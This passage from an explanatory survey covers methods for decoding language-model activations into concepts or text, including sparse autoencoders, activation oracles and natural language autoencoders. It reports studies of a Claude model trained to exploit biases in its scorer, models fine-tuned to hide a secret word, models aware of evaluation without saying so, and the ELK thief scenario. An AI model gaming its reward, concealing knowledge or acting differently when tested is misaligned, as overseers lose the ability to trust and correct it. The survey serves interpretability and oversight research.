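In one dimension, for instance, *F* might be 0.5 + 0.1*xy*, which has a mixed derivative of 0.1. Nudging only the name leaves the probability at 0.5, but nudging both in the same direction raises it.

The researchers scored the decoded statements by the *Jaccard index*, the number of statements in both the decoded and true sets divided by the number in either. If the probes find every concept but swap the two people's countries, four of the six decoded statements are right and the index is 4/8, or 0.5. On the stories and translations, the probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. When a prompt injection, a backdoor or gender bias distorted the model's answers, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text.

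The design infers the relation from the category, so it records any country next to a name as the place where that person lives. A text saying that Alice had left Laos could therefore yield LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The algorithm also has to assign every country it finds to someone, even if the text doesn't connect it to anyone.

The binding code may shift as well. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds a binding subspace whose position varies between contexts, although consistent mappings connect the positions. A binding decoder may therefore need realigning from one text to the next, just as a probe does when it is moved to another model. The paper also reports that the subspace captured the stated binding when its account was tested on a text about a female chief executive, where the stereotype and the stated facts disagree.

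An older design uses the language model to encode the statement too. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) turned candidate statements about beakers of coloured liquid into sentences and encoded each with the model under study. A classifier then compared each encoding with the average activation at the words that introduced the beaker. This makes new statements easy to add, but the researcher still has to supply them and know which tokens to read.

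### Sparse dictionaries with labels added later

All these probes require a researcher to choose the concepts in advance. Sparse autoencoders, like the sparse coding described earlier, learn a dictionary of directions, called *features*, without labels. For each activation, the encoder returns the strengths of thousands of features. People or language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

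A label can be wrong even if the feature is real. If the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly are all about chess openings, "chess openings" looks like a good label, but texts that activate it more weakly might show that it responds to any numbered list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label may perform well on one set of data and fail on another. A label should therefore predict when the feature is active on texts that weren't used to choose it.

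*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) automates feature naming by injecting a feature's direction into a language model, which then completes the phrase "The target concept is:". The model learned to do this from features that already had written explanations. It can produce names quickly, but they carry over any errors in those explanations.

The dictionary is another source of error. Barez and colleagues list dead features (which never activate), duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random weights. They also list *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a bird feature might not activate on penguins because penguins have their own feature. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing.

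*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit that shows how a decoder's coverage of concepts matters. Anthropic had trained the audited Claude model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual biases, but none that represented them as biases of a scoring system. Giving the autoencoder to an automated auditor did not reliably help the auditor find the root cause.

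### Decoders that answer in text

A language model can also serve as the decoder, which removes the need for a fixed list of concepts. The main designs differ in what the decoder learns from.

| Decoder | What goes in | Training | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Usually one activation, plus a prompt | None if the decoder is a copy of the model under study | A completion of the prompt |
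| LatentQA decoder | A sequence of activations and a question | Questions about instructions given to the model | An answer |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | A broad mixture of tasks | An answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | Rebuilding the activation from its description | A description |

With Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher inserts an activation into a prompt and lets the model continue. To find a country's currency, for example, the researcher might insert the activation for the country's name into "The official currency of …". This again assumes that the format carries over, so that the decoder can interpret a middle-layer activation wherever the researcher inserts it. In common practice, the researcher tries every layer of the decoder, which allows 32 guesses if there are 32 layers,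 and counts a success if any output contains the answer.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the decoder to handle the change of format, using a data set of 16,732 items. For example, they told Llama-3-8B to act like a pirate, then asked it an ordinary question. The decoder received activations from layer 15 and learned to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?". Given activations from the instruction itself, the decoder could simply copy the instruction's words. The researchers therefore sometimes supplied only activations from the question that followed, which contained information from the instruction through attention.

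On six kinds of factual question, such as which sport an athlete plays, the decoder averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes. Pan and colleagues also gave the model a hidden instruction to imitate a famous scientist. The decoder identified the scientist more accurately than GPT-4, which saw only the visible conversation. This supports the claim that the activations contain information missing from the visible text. But the hidden instruction was part of the model's input, so the decoder may have recovered the instruction's words.

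Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. These combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no classification and the task of predicting the words before or after an activation. The oracle receives each activation *v* by adding it to the activation *h* at a placeholder token:

*h*(new) = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

Dividing by ‖*v*‖ discards the activation's length, so an oracle can't distinguish an activation from one twice as long in the same direction. This probably matters little in most language models, which normalise activations before using them, but it makes the method unsuitable for any representation that encodes information in overall length.

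Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another test gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. The subtraction removes much of the prompt's contribution, so the oracle's answer is more likely to concern what fine-tuning changed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a later recipe that supplies activations from every layer and includes some training on predicting the next step of a model's written reasoning.

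If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence by itself that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. Fluent answers can also be uninformative or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also found that oracles' written confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree can reduce invented answers, although repeated samples can share the same mistake.

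### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

LatentQA and oracles need questions with known answers. The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs none for its main training. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a description *z*. Another, the reconstructor, turns *z* back into an activation. They train together to minimise

average of ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖².

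Starting from untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text up to each activation. After this step, the descriptions typically recovered 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that allowed better reconstruction, and the share rose to 60 to 80%.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. The two parts could develop a private code, with meanings that no reader would guess. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning. The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were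 right more often when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether the content of a description affects the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The steering worked about half the time, and the couplet usually ended in "mouse" or "house". However, this edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a scoring rule that favoured even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something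 the model used in choosing, because the edit mentioned no particular number.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Given an activation for LeBron James, a text decoder could recover the name and answer "basketball" from facts learned in its own training, even if the model under study had never learned his sport. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this directly.

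They first gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations. It averaged 64% on the same six kinds of factual question, matching a LatentQA decoder in their reproduction. On a second model, Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline scored 68% and the decoder 61%. The decoder's large lead over linear probes is therefore little evidence of what the activations add.

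Next they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3, which again averaged 64%. The activations contained enough of the text to explain the decoder's success, though this doesn't prove that the decoder worked by recovering the text.

In the most informative test, the researchers fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of invented people, so only that model had learned the facts. The table shows how often each method named a person's country.

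| Biographies | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Countries shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| People and countries invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder reached 72% by guessing a likely country from the name. It failed when names no longer helped, although the fine-tuned model had learned the facts.

The researchers then trained the decoder on the invented world as well. Its average score across six attributes, such as favourite food, was 24% when the model under study had learned that world and 27% when it hadn't. A faithful decoder should have scored much lower in the second case. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both scores, but the comparison gives no evidence that the decoder was reading what the other model had learned.

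Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and a decoder trained on a fairly narrow data set, so their results don't settle the matter for newer decoders. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that secrets fine-tuned into a model are the decisive test, because someone who reads only the transcript can't find them. Newer decoders do better on this test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained three versions of each of four base models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The decoders had seen only the base models, but their descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. The three versions of each model read the same text, so recovering the input can't explain why the descriptions differed.

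These secrets may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow fine-tuning can leave an unusually strong trace. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by making 90% of the fine-tuning data for their secret-word models general conversation. Reusing a decoder on altered models also has limits. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders worked without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, but reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest of the four models. The autoencoders' descriptions of vectors made by adding and subtracting activations, as in word analogies, mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. Such a vector doesn't come from any single text that a decoder could recover.

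Passing an input-only baseline is useful but inconclusive evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify hidden attributes, such as the native language of a person who had written an essay in English. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, the model did better with descriptions of a few activations than with the essay. The descriptions evidently made something explicit that the model didn't report from the text. It is harder to tell whether the model had already inferred the writer's language or the verbaliser inferred it from traces of the text.

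The same doubt applies to the audit of the Claude model that exploited biases. Auditors could find the root cause without the training data when they used a natural language autoencoder, but not when they used sparse autoencoders. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held the relevant knowledge. This may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy learned it from the same data. It does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model was using that knowledge at a particular token.

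Swapping activations is a more direct check. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed, swaps the activation for another, and tests whether the ranking of the candidates changes. A researcher can test an oracle in a similar way, by keeping the question fixed and checking whether the answer changes with the activation.

A decoder's answer can also come from the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasing changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed. If the true preference is *m* and the order adds a bias δ, the two scores are *m* + δ and *m* − δ, and their average is *m*. Averaging cancels a constant preference for the first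 or last option, but not a general tendency to answer "evaluation".

The results also depend on how researchers combine descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens per transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned one. This rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They compared this with a false-alarm rate of about 4% from ordinary coding sessions. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of a false mention, 50 descriptions would flag 4.9% of transcripts. At 1% they would flag 39%. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model believed it was being tested. The rate did rise and fall as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from that belief,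 which supports the method.

### When no human concept fits

All these methods end in words or categories that people already have. A network might use a variable that none of them describes. Suppose it chooses moves by

*m* = 0.6*a* + 0.8*r*,

where *a* is how exposed the enemy king is, *r* is a pattern nobody has named, and the two are independent with equal variance. If the activation contains only *m*, a probe for king exposure explains 36% of the variance in *a*. It would be natural to report a weak or noisy representation of king safety. In fact the network represents *m* exactly, and the mismatch is in the label.

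Interventions can reveal a variable that human concepts miss. If swapping the whole activation changes the move far more than swapping only the part that human concepts predict, something in the remainder affects the move. This test doesn't show what the variable means. A natural language autoencoder has the same difficulty, because its descriptions must use ordinary words, and the 20 to 40% of variance they leave unexplained could include variables that are hard to put into words.

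*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a more serious version. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief may take the diamond and make the camera picture look normal. The system's internal model may represent the theft, and the goal is to train a *reporter* that reads this model and answers whether the diamond is still there.

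Two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in training: a *direct translator*, which turns the system's own representation into an answer, and a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would say. Both give the same answers as long as people label every training example correctly. They differ when the camera fools the person, because the human simulator then gives the same wrong answer the person would.

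More training data of the same kind can't separate the two reporters, because they agree on all of it. The human simulator may be easier to learn if the system's representation is very different from human concepts, since translating it could take more computation than predicting a person's answer. LatentQA faces this risk. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's concepts may not match people's, and that their method can't fix the mismatch because it is built into the training data.

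The tests with invented biographies are simpler because the researcher knows the truth and can score the decoder. The hard cases for a reporter are questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers can imitate these by training the reporter on questions that a poorly informed labeller answers correctly, then testing it on questions that the labeller gets wrong but a better-informed judge gets right. A reporter that gives the same answers as the judge has passed a useful test, but it could still be simulating someone as well informed as the judge.

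### Three questions about a future chessboard

"Decode the board three moves from now" can become three narrower targets for the same chess network.

| Target | Source of labels | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: will the player win a piece by its third move? | A chess engine | Similar positions with different answers |
| Relation: which piece will land on which square? | The network's preferred line | Pairs of pieces and squares matched at random |
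| Plan: is the player preparing to attack the king? | Games that the network plays on from the position | Positions of the same type, then steering |

To check a probe for the concept, researchers would fit the same kind of probe to the network's input and to an untrained network. They would also build pairs of positions that offer the same captures now, where only one position leads to winning a piece later. A probe that only counts available captures would be right half the time on these pairs. The engine's labels are suitable only for positions that the network plays correctly.

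To decode the relation between a piece and its destination, a probe can take two activations, one from the piece's current square and one from a possible destination, and score the pair as the bilinear probe did for Leela. Suppose two pieces will each move to a different one of two squares. A decoder that detects all four squares but not which piece goes where will still pair them correctly half the time by chance, so the researchers should score pairing separately from detection. They could then use activation patching to replace the activation at the destination and check that the network's preference for the first move changes.

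The plan is the hardest to label. Researchers could let the network play on many times from each position and label the position as attacking if the network usually moves several pieces towards the enemy king. Suppose 70% of positions where the opponent has castled kingside get this label, compared with 20% of the others, and the two types are equally common. A probe that reads only where the enemy king stands would then be right 75% of the time. To show that it reads the plan, a probe has to distinguish attacking from non-attacking positions *within* each type, including in openings absent from its training data.

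Even then, the probe may be reading features that make an attack attractive rather than an intention to attack. Steering can help to distinguish the two. If the probe reads an intention, adding its direction should make attacking moves more likely, and by more than adding directions for unrelated concepts, such as the number of pawns left. The network evaluates each position afresh, so it may have no lasting intention and just tend to choose moves that add up to an attack. In that case, the probe for the plan could fail while the other two succeed.
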